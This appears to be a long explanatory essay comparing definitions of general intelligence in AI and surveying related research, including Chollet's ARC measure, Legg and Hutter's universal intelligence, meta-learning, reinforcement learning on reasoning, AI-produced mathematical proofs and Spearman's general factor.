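Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a scope of tasks, taking account of priors, experience and generalization difficulty. He quantifies these terms using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses usually has to contain nearly all of them. A skill can also be written as a program, so we can ask how long the shortest program with that skill is, and how much of it someone would still have to write if they could reuse material they already had.

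The scope is the set of tasks that count. Each task has a value, which is zero if nobody cares about it, and a skill threshold the system must reach to solve it. Chollet would choose tasks that matter to people.

A curriculum consists of the situations a system encounters while training on a task, its responses and the feedback it receives. The same system may do well with one curriculum and badly with another.

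Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of a good solution that would still have to be written by someone who already had the untrained system and the shortest program that did perfectly in training. It is 0 if that program also works in the test. Suppose a system has to label numbers, and learns in training that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest programs that fits these examples labels all positive numbers "true" and all others "false". It fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right.

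Priors also run from 0 to 1, and are the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system contains before training. Irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing to this share, so knowing French history does not raise a system's priors in pharmacy.

Chollet measures experience by adding up the relevant new information that the system receives at each step and dividing the sum by the length of the solution. Suppose a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a course and a slow learner needs a hundred. Chollet counts only ten steps for the fast learner, even if it continues the course, and all hundred for the slow one. The slow learner may need the same information many times, so its experience can exceed 1.

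For each task, the formula is then

value × skill × expected value of [difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

and the system's intelligence is the average over the scope. The expected value weights each curriculum by its probability, and a curriculum that fails to bring the system up to the threshold contributes nothing.

Two systems might reach the same score on a task of difficulty 0.6, with priors of 0.2 each and value times skill set to 1. If the first needs experience of 0.1, its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1) = 2.0. If the second needs experience of 1.0, its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. They would score equally on a test of skill, but on Chollet's measure the first is four times as intelligent as the second on this task. If the first reached the threshold with only half of its curricula, its ratio would fall to 1.0.

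Built-in knowledge lowers a system's score because it adds to the priors, and it can lower the score further by reducing the task's difficulty for that system. A system that starts with the complete solution scores zero on that task, however well it performs, because the difficulty is zero.

What a language model learned about nursing in pretraining is part of its priors if we treat the finished model as the system, and part of its experience if the system is the untrained network together with its training procedure. It counts against the model in both cases. A nurse's years at school would also count against her if we started from birth, so a fair comparison has to start both learners at a similar point.

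For simplicity, Chollet also assumes that the system starts each task with only its built-in priors. He says the framework could include lifelong learning, but under the current formula a system scores no higher for remembering one ward's routines and using them on the next.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly. To prove that a program is the shortest with a certain output, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these may run for a very long time, and Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. The scope may also contain infinitely many tasks. Chollet therefore recommends comparing systems with similar priors to see which needs less experience to reach a fixed level of skill.

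He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) for this purpose. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only knowledge that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as how to count small numbers and that objects persist and some things pursue goals.

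### Success in every computable environment

A dozen years earlier, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used some of the same mathematics to measure something rather different. They consider an agent that receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. The total reward in any environment is at most 1. An agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected total rewards in all the environments that a computer could simulate.

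The weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest description of the environment. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. A perfect result in the 10-bit environment therefore counts as much as perfect results in 1,024 of the 20-bit ones. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that prefer the simplest explanation that fits their observations. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher, because this helps a little in almost every environment.

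The measure directly scores only performance, but an agent usually has to learn to do well because nobody tells it which environment it is in. It may earn less reward while it is learning. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly earns 0.9 a turn with one that earns 0.2 a turn while it explores for 80 turns and 1.0 a turn from then on. After 100 turns, the first agent has earned about 90 and the second about 36. After 1,000 turns, the first has earned about 900 and the second about 936. Whether slow learning matters depends on how long the agent has and when the rewards come.

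Universal intelligence does not, however, penalize an agent for its priors, so an impossibly large table of answers worked out in advance could score very highly. Legg and Hutter accept this, and write that they "simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". Chollet would give the table zero for every task whose solution it already contained. In this respect universal intelligence is closer to the coverage view, but it uses an infinite list of tasks instead of a list of human skills.

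Legg and Hutter's measure is not computable, for the same reason as Chollet's. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) is an attempt to adapt it for evaluating real agents. Chollet mainly objects that the measure is meant to put every kind of intelligence on one absolute scale. He thinks that a measure needs a definite scope and that human tasks are the only scope we can sensibly assess at present. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialized for human senses.

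### Skills that have to change

Another argument for the learning view is that a skill, in the ordinary sense of the word, includes the ability to learn from new situations. When we say that somebody can negotiate, we expect her to adjust to an opponent who tries something she has never seen, even if she does badly at first. A game-playing program with fixed behaviour might beat a professional over five games but lose to him over a hundred, because he learns its habits and adjusts, while the program keeps playing the same way.

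If that is right, a test that never changes can overstate a machine's abilities. Drugs, tax rules and competitors' tactics all change, so most jobs require people to keep adjusting. Learning would then be part of almost every skill on the list, and a separate entry would not fully account for it, whether that entry was worth ten points or forty.

The argument is weaker for skills that hardly change, such as multiplication. It also depends on how quickly a system has to adapt. A developer who retrains a model every few months can keep up with tax law, but not with an opponent who changes tactics halfway through a match. Supporters of the coverage view can accept the point and write tests in which the rules change partway through. A model can also change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed, as the bank's customer service agents did when they improved by keeping notes.

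Some people who hold this view have also claimed that trained models can do almost nothing beyond what was in their training data. That claim was already doubtful in 2025, and it is very hard to defend now that AI has proved famous open conjectures in mathematics.

### Knowledge and automatic checking

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, makes a narrower version of this argument. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it accepts that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence and can handle tasks further from their training than earlier models could. But it says they can automate work only in fields where they learned enough in pretraining and where their answers can be checked exactly. The foundation concludes that a model's ability to reason depends on its knowledge of the field, and finds this strange because it says human reasoning has no such limit.

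This would explain the jagged frontier without assuming that models have an odd kind of mind. Models would be strong where companies had paid for data and automatic checkers, and weak elsewhere. Training is still specific to particular tasks, but the model now learns how to reason through a kind of task as well as the answers. A company can have a model invent thousands of puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, then repeat this until it has millions of examples. A supposedly new puzzle may then be very similar to one from training. The model's skill still comes from adding training data, but the data are now chains of reasoning.

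The foundation thinks this has happened with the first two versions of ARC, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours in the instructions. Yet the model's reasoning referred to the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers, such as green for 3. This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but much weaker evidence that it would have failed without that material, since knowing that 3 is green doesn't solve a puzzle.

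Successes in mathematics fit this account quite well, because much of mathematics is written down and computers can check formal proofs. Successes in fields where computers can't check the answers would be harder to explain this way.

The contrast with people seems overstated, since a doctor also reasons much better about a rash than about a contract. But she can start learning contract law from a textbook and a few examples, without anyone building a machine to mark thousands of her attempts. It is probably better to compare how much help people and AI systems need to become competent in a new field.

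### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) still emphasize learning but want to drop the word "general". They argue that people are specialists. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to survive, such as walking and recognizing objects, and we notice our limits so rarely that we mistake this specialization for generality. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. He is excellent compared with other people, but ordinary computers play far better, and it isn't especially hard to write a program that beats him.

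They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence in place of AGI. A system has this kind of intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to him calling human-like intelligence general and using human intelligence as the benchmark.

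Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that an earlier statement of the argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people's limited time and memory let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

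This last point is true, but it doesn't show that "general" is the wrong word. Chollet agrees that human intelligence has limits and compares it to physical fitness. Very fit people can run, swim and climb mountains, and it's useful to say that one person is fitter than another, even though no human body can survive on Venus. Goldfeder and colleagues call generality "in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms, but the word "general" is often used in a limited sense. A general hospital, for example, treats many kinds of illness but doesn't treat animals.

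Their proposal to measure speed raises a more practical problem. A developer can make a system learn twice as fast by running it on faster computers, or store a ready-made program for each of a thousand tasks so that the system seems to adapt to any of them immediately. Chollet counts priors and experience to catch such stored programs. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open which tasks are useful enough to count.

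There is some tension between adaptability and the specialization in their title. They admire AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and they don't expect one system to be the best at both that and folding laundry. But AlphaFold doesn't need to learn anything else. The ability to adapt has to be in whatever produces such specialists, which today is mostly a team of researchers with a lot of computers. Chollet similarly attributes the general intelligence behind a chess program to its programmers.

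### A fast learner with no skills

One objection to the learning view is that a fast learner who knows nothing is not yet useful. A hospital with a full ward needs a nurse tonight, and Sutskever's bright 15-year-old would take years to become one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, worries that a definition based on learning efficiency could draw effort away from the accurate systems people need.

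The usual reply is that Chollet is defining intelligence, not usefulness. His formula also gives no credit to a learner that never reaches the threshold of skill. This is reasonable, but it means that an employer can learn little from a high score about what a system can do on its first day. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes the more moderate position that efficient learning is clearly a sign of intelligence but probably isn't all that people mean by the word.

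Chen also points out that in many studies children learn better than adults, so the definition seems to imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. The threshold helps answer this objection too. A six-year-old may pick up a language more easily than her mother, but no lessons will make her competent at tax law this year, so she scores zero on that task. Her mother could easily score higher across a broad range of adult tasks.

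Another of Chen's objections is harder to answer. Suppose one student gets 90% of a course right after 10 hours and 99% after 100 hours, while another needs 20 hours to reach 90% but only 60 to reach 99%. The first learns more efficiently if the threshold is 90%, and the second does if it is 99%. Chollet requires anyone comparing learners to fix a threshold, which makes the result definite, but a different threshold could reverse it.

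### Which resource to count

Chollet measures learning efficiency by how much information a learner needs, and says that computing power, time, energy and risk could also be relevant. The choice of resource can determine whether a model or a person counts as the better learner. A model can store hundreds of thousands of facts in a short time, so it is much better than any person if we measure time, but it may be much worse if we measure how many examples it needs.

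The ARC Prize Foundation counts only the actions a player takes in its newest benchmark, a set of unfamiliar games. This allows a direct comparison with people and penalizes a system that tries everything blindly. But a system can calculate for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in cost-efficiency.

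One reply is to measure efficiency by whichever resource is scarce in the situation. A hospital can't let a system make 500 mistakes with patients, so the number of trials matters far more there than the electricity bill. A programmer can easily run a test 500 times and may care more about the cost of computing. This is sensible, but it gives each system several learning efficiencies, and somebody has to decide how to combine them. The coverage view has the same problem with its domain scores.

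### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems are a more mathematical objection. They imply that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average. For example, a program might see the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and have to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences, and each pair of first digits is followed once by 0 and once by 1. A program that always repeats the second digit is right for four of the eight sequences, and so is a program that always guesses the opposite or follows any other rule.

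Goldfeder and colleagues use this result against definitions that require success on anything computable. Legg and Hutter had already answered that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they give simple environments more weight, so a learner that looks for simple patterns can do better than average. Chollet similarly points out that the problems we meet in this universe are not a random sample of all possible problems. He concludes that every learner has to make assumptions, and that people learn so well because they are born with good ones.

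Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with limited energy can't be good at everything, because dividing its energy among infinitely many tasks would leave almost none for each. This argument works against a system that must master every task in advance, but it is less convincing against one that learns on demand, which spends energy only on the tasks it meets. The theorems do rule out a learner that is the best at every possible problem, but the learning view doesn't require one. A learner can still be good at the kinds of problems people face, as people are.

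### The definition and its test

Tests of the ability to learn may be narrower than the definition. Aguilera Briones warns that the learning view can shrink in practice to skill at one class of abstract puzzles. For example, a system could excel at coloured-grid puzzles and still be unable to learn a job.

Legg and Hutter answer complaints of this kind with an analogy to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although no finite set of tests can check for every regularity. If they defined it instead as a sequence that passes certain tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to keep the strict definition and improve the tests. This argument protects Chollet's definition, but it means that a high score on ARC can't settle whether a system is generally intelligent.

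A system may solve an ARC puzzle without having learned the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a system that has solved a puzzle can apply the same rule in closely related cases, as it should be able to if it has acquired the skill.

The ARC Prize Foundation has tried to make its own tests broader. Players start its games without knowing the rules or the goal, so they have to explore and work out what to aim for. This partly addresses another of Aguilera Briones's criticisms, that Chollet's definition leaves out whether a system can set its own goals. To keep the games distinct, the designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

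All the games still use a coloured grid, and people can finish most of them in a few minutes. Like the puzzles in tests of fluid intelligence, they do not show whether a system would remember weeks later what it had learned.

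## The view that learning many skills produces the ability to learn

Supporters of the emergence view think that having skills and being able to learn are less separate than the other two views suggest. A learner with limited memory can store a separate solution for each of ten tasks, but not for each of a million. Using one method for many tasks takes less space. If the tasks vary enough, the most compact method may be to work out from a few examples what a task requires. That method would also work on tasks the learner has never seen, so learning the coverage view's long list of skills would teach the learner how to learn new ones.

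Kriuk, who rejects this view, describes its boldest version, in which the structure of general intelligence lies in the regularities of any large and diverse enough body of data, and a large enough model will extract it. A supporter could hold a weaker version, in which the ability to learn grows with the variety of training but extends only to new tasks that resemble the old ones in some way.

### Learning to learn

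Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, and it has two loops. In the inner loop, the learner sees a few examples of one task and attempts it. In the outer loop, a training procedure measures how well the learner did, adjusts the learner slightly and moves on to another task. Adjustments that help with most tasks add up and soon outweigh those that help with only one.

Jonathan Baxter worked out some of the mathematics in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000). Suppose a group of tasks has a common structure, as recognising different handwritten letters does. A learner has to find both that structure and the details of each task. Examples from every task provide evidence about the structure, so a learner that studies many tasks together needs fewer examples of each. If, for illustration, the structure takes 1,000 examples to find and the details of a task take 10, a learner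 with a single task needs about 1,010 examples. With a hundred tasks, it needs about 20 for each, because the tasks split the 1,000 between them. Once it has found the structure, it can learn another task of the same kind from about 10 examples.

Baxter's guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the training tasks, so it gives no reason to expect that a system with long practice at handwriting will learn nursing any faster.

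### Learning from the context

Most meta-learning experiments set up both loops deliberately. Language models acquired something similar as a by-product of pretraining, because ordinary text is full of small tasks. A page may contain a list of English words with their French translations, or a column of rivers and their lengths. To predict the next entry, a model must infer the kind of list from the earlier lines. Pretraining therefore strengthens the weights that help a model use patterns in its context, including patterns that occur in only one passage.

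Suppose a user types three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets the calculation for one token use the numbers for earlier tokens. The calculation for the fourth word can so combine its meaning with the pattern in the three pairs, and the model gives a high probability to its French translation. Since the weights don't change, everything the model has picked up from the examples is in these intermediate numbers.

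OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), made this ability famous. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its context, and larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones. It could also read the definition of an invented word and use the word in a sensible sentence. But the researchers said it was unclear whether the model learned new tasks from the examples or only recognised tasks it had already met in training. If it only recognised them, in-context learning would be a way of choosing among skills the model already had.

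Garg, Tsipras and colleagues studied this question with simpler tasks in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on sequences of inputs and outputs. Each sequence used a new mathematical function, and they tested the transformers on functions that hadn't appeared in training. For linear functions, the transformers' predictions were about as accurate as those of the best standard statistical method. Other transformers learned to predict the outputs of small neural networks and of decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

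The decision trees help to answer one of Kriuk's objections, that a large transformer faced with a problem better suited to a decision tree "remains a transformer". Its structure doesn't turn into a decision tree, and neither does a person's brain, but a transformer with fixed weights can still carry out a calculation that works well on decision trees.

### How many tasks it takes

Garg and colleagues trained their models on an unlimited supply of different functions. Real training data contain a finite number of tasks, so a model might perform well by memorising them. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tests when a model stops memorising tasks.

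In their experiment, each task is a hidden list of eight numbers. An example consists of eight random numbers and an answer. To get the answer, a program multiplies each random number by the hidden number in the same position, adds up the results and adds a little random noise. The model sees a sequence of up to 16 examples of the same task and has to predict each answer before seeing it. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in training up to about a million but kept the total number of sequences at 128 million, so a model trained on fewer tasks practised each one more often.

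They compared the models with the best possible strategy for the training tasks and the best possible strategy for new tasks. The first is a memoriser, which knows all the training tasks, checks how well each one fits the examples so far, and averages their predictions, giving much more weight to the tasks that fit well. The second is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that allows for any list of hidden numbers and picks the one with the smallest total of squared errors plus a small penalty for large numbers.

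The difference is easier to see with one hidden number instead of eight. Suppose the training tasks have hidden numbers 1 and 4, and a new task has the hidden number 3. In its examples, an input of 1 gives 3 and an input of 2 gives 6, so the right answer for an input of 3 is 9. The memoriser can choose only 1 or 4, so it picks 4, the better fit, and predicts 12. Ridge regression, with the same noise level as in the experiment, estimates the hidden number as 15 ÷ 5.25, or about 2.86, and predicts about 8.6.

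With up to about 64 training tasks, the models behaved like the memoriser, and so did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they began to beat the memoriser on new ones. Extra training on the same tasks made a model behave more like the memoriser until the number of tasks reached a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, extra training made the model behave more like ridge regression, and it solved new tasks almost as well as possible. It is surprising that the models learned this general method, because memorising would still have given a lower error in training.

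Raventós and colleagues checked whether the models above the threshold had failed to memorise only because they hadn't trained for long enough. They trained a smaller model for four times as long, and its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. They also tested models on tasks halfway between two training tasks. Models trained on 32 tasks did no better than the memoriser, and models trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

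The threshold also rose slowly as the tasks became more complex. It was roughly 16,000 tasks for lists of eight numbers, 33,000 for 16 numbers and 66,000 for 32. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with their length, so the models needed training on a smaller and smaller fraction of them. This favours the emergence view, because nobody could train a model on every combination of human skills. However, making the small models larger raised their threshold. A model with more room to memorise may need more varied training before it generalises.

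The experiment shows that training on a finite set of tasks can produce a method that works outside the set, and that adding more data of the same kind can make a model worse at new tasks. It is weaker evidence about large language models, because every new task was still linear regression with different numbers. The models had learned how to learn one family of tasks and couldn't have done an unrelated one, such as continuing a list of French words. Raventós and colleagues suggest that large models might solve language tasks quite unlike their training text, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them.

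### An agent that runs its own tests

Google DeepMind applied the same idea to tasks that required action with its Adaptive Agent, or AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). It trained AdA by reinforcement learning in a simulated three-dimensional world that could generate a vast number of small games. In a typical game, certain objects turn into others when they touch, and the player has to produce a particular object. Some of the rules are hidden, so the player has to discover them by experimenting. AdA played each game several times in a row and remembered its earlier attempts. A program chose training games that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA.

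The researchers then froze AdA's weights and gave it human-designed games it had never played. It tested combinations of objects and used the results in later attempts. It improved within minutes, about as quickly as human players. Larger networks and richer sets of training games both improved its ability to adapt.

AdA is better evidence than regression for the kind of learning a new nurse does, because it had to discover the rules by acting. But all its games took place in the same world, with similar objects and the same kinds of rules. It also needed billions of steps of practice before it could learn a game in minutes.

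### Evidence that skills are separate

Other research suggests that training mostly adds skills one at a time. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows, while particular abilities often appear suddenly. It proposes that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, and that the network learns the most frequently used pieces first.

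Suppose the second most useful piece comes up a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. Suppose also that each missing piece adds the same amount of error whenever a text requires it. After a model has learned the first *n* pieces, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, so going from 100 pieces to 200 halves it. The total error falls smoothly even though the model learns each piece all at once. The researchers reproduced this pattern in a network that had to learn many small, unrelated tasks of different frequencies. They also grouped a language model's predictions by how each one would change the weights in training, and found clusters that looked like separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list.

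If this is right, it helps explain the jagged frontier, since a model would lack skills that its training rarely called for. It also seems to count against the emergence view, because a bigger model would have more skills but might be no better at learning. However, one of those skills could itself be a way of learning. Raventós and colleagues mention induction heads, small circuits inside a transformer that complete patterns by copying earlier tokens. They can continue a pattern that first appeared only a few lines earlier. Because they are useful in nearly every text, a model should acquire them early according to Michaud and colleagues' theory.

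### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises the same question about later training. It makes models much better at mathematics and programming, but perhaps only by making them use their existing abilities more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem.

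Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A model with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. The researchers compared pretrained models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

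Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had answered 25 of these correctly, and its reasoning was valid in at least one attempt at 24 of them. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made good solutions more likely without adding new ones, and had made some rare solutions disappear. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked answers, did expand the range of problems the model could solve.

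*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason for the limit. A common training method gives the model several attempts at a problem, subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. If one attempt in four succeeds, the success gets a value of about 1.7 and each failure gets about −0.6, so the training makes steps like those in the success more likely. If all four fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, even though problems like this would extend its abilities most.

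Cai and colleagues got round this by showing the model a few worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of what it could solve in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five small models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas with plain reinforcement learning it fell by half a point. This shows that training can push a model past its old limit, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher.

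Other replies didn't use a teacher. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wider range of problems. It learned to solve some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied more directly how a model might gain a new skill. They invented functions that changed strings of letters, and first taught a model what each function did. They then used reinforcement learning on problems in which the model had to apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle pairs of functions it had never seen together, and longer chains than any in its training. Ordinary training on the correct answers to the same problems didn't have this effect.

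The skill of combining functions also carried over to a different kind of puzzle without any practice at combining steps there, but only if the model already knew the new puzzle's basic operations. That fits the emergence view quite well, but it also suggests that a model can learn a general way of combining skills and still need somebody to supply the individual skills. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* takes models' lower scores on more complex grid puzzles as a sign that they are still poor at combining rules, but its figures date from February 2026.

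The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one also matters less as tasks get longer. If a pretrained model has an even chance of getting each step of a 1,000-step proof right, its chance of completing the proof is about 1 in 10 to the power of 301, so no feasible number of attempts would be enough. If training raises its success rate to 99.9% a step, the chance becomes about 37%. The pretrained model could already do each step, but in practice only the trained model can produce the proof. Yue and colleagues used problems short enough for the pretrained model to catch up with the trained one when given a few hundred attempts, which is much less likely for research mathematics.

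### Proofs of open problems

Results in mathematics most clearly refute the claim, still common in 2025, that models produce no new ideas. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) reports djbinder's count that, of 300 ranked major open problems, 95 were solved in 2026, 88 by AI systems or people working with them and seven by people working without AI.

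Those problems had no published solutions for a model to copy. The proofs might still use only known methods, applied persistently. The largest single batch of results, which OpenAI published in October 2026 and which covers 372 open problems, gives some evidence about this. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by searching through cases. Most of the others proved or disproved a general statement.

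Some of the proofs join existing tools in ways nobody had thought of. One restricts where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, which determines how regularly the primes are spaced. It introduces a new technique, but its stated main contribution is making two existing methods work together. The mathematician Roman Sauer had a favourite trick of replacing a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he said the trick had turned up in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he called both deeply creative. He also repeated the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them. If a person can be creative by finding a new use for an old trick, it would be odd to deny that a model can.

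Another of the proofs shows that no algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that this was true for solutions in whole numbers. They had hoped to extend the result by defining the whole numbers within the fractions in a particular way, but nobody could do it. The model's proof doesn't use such a definition. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

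### General ability or one field in depth

These results show that models can produce new ideas, but the results could still reflect deep training in one well-documented field where answers can be checked automatically. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) expected AI to produce new scientific knowledge in such fields, but said that machines able to adapt very efficiently and produce paradigm-shifting innovation were still science fiction. The proofs make the claim about innovation look rash. They are weaker evidence about efficient adaptation, because the models had trained extensively on mathematics before attempting the problems.

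OpenAI's mathematical results are some evidence of generality within mathematics. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the 372 results. Leech and colleagues report that the results cover most broad areas of mathematics and took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each. An algebraist can't usually take up a problem in geometry and solve it that afternoon. A system that can solve problems in so many areas this quickly has at least a very wide range of skills, and probably methods that work across many areas.

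The success rate is harder to interpret. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on roughly 9% of them, an extraordinary rate for problems that specialists had failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom had earlier tried to avoid relying on announced successes by choosing 68 open problems in advance for *FrontierMath Erdős*. With a budget of $300 a problem, the best of five models solved 3% and the others solved none. The October results soon exceeded those scores, but a fixed list is still useful because it also records failures. If the failures cluster in areas with little literature, that would support the explanation from deep coverage.

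Proving theorems is also only part of a mathematician's work. dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI makes him about 50% more productive, though it can often do in minutes what would take him hours. He lists several parts of the work, including thinking of theorems worth proving and organising the results clearly, and finds AI good at some and still bad at others. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, thinks mathematicians should keep deciding which mathematics is interesting. His proposal is mostly about who should choose, and a model might turn out to be good at choosing too.

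A more direct test is to train a model on mathematics alone and see what else improves. Huan, Li and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first compared more than 20 models that developers had trained to reason. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. They then trained versions of one model on mathematical problems alone. The versions that learned by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while those that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost some general abilities.

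So practice in mathematics can help outside mathematics, depending on the training method. This supports the emergence view, though the evidence comes from a model with only 14 billion weights and from tasks, such as science questions and planning, that its pretraining had already covered. The model may have become better at using what it knew, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Showing that it had become a better learner would have required counting how many examples it needed to become competent in a field missing from its pretraining, before and after the mathematics training.

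## Whether human intelligence is one ability or many

Supporters of the coverage view and the learning view both use people as their standard example of general intelligence. The first group points to the many things an educated adult can do, and the second to how quickly she can learn something new. Both assume that human intelligence is unified enough to serve as a standard, but psychologists have disagreed about this for more than a century.

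### Spearman's general factor

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. A correlation measures this tendency, from 0 if scores on one test don't help predict scores on the other to 1 if they predict them perfectly. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, report that the correlation averages about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of mental tests.

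Spearman's explanation was that every test draws on one general ability, which he called *g*, and on an ability specific to that test. Some tests draw on *g* more than others, and a test's loading is its correlation with *g*. If two tests share only *g*, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for telling musical notes apart. Vocabulary and puzzles then correlate at 0.63, and arithmetic and notes at 0.48. If we instead pair vocabulary with notes and arithmetic with puzzles, the correlations are 0.54 and 0.56. The product of the two correlations is about 0.302 in both cases. Spearman looked for this equality in real scores and took it as a sign of a general factor.

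Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary of test scores from *g* as a cause of them, such as mental speed or a particular brain network. The evidence for *g* as a summary is strong. Quite different sets of tests produce almost the same *g*, with correlations above 0.95, and it predicts education, health and job performance. But a summary can predict these outcomes even if it doesn't correspond to a single mental ability.

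### Thomson's thousand abilities

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that Spearman's pattern could arise without a general factor. His later version of the argument is simpler. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, equally important abilities, each independent of the others. If two tests each draw on a random half of them, chosen separately, about 250 abilities will be in both halves. People who are strong in those 250 will do better on both tests, so the scores will correlate.

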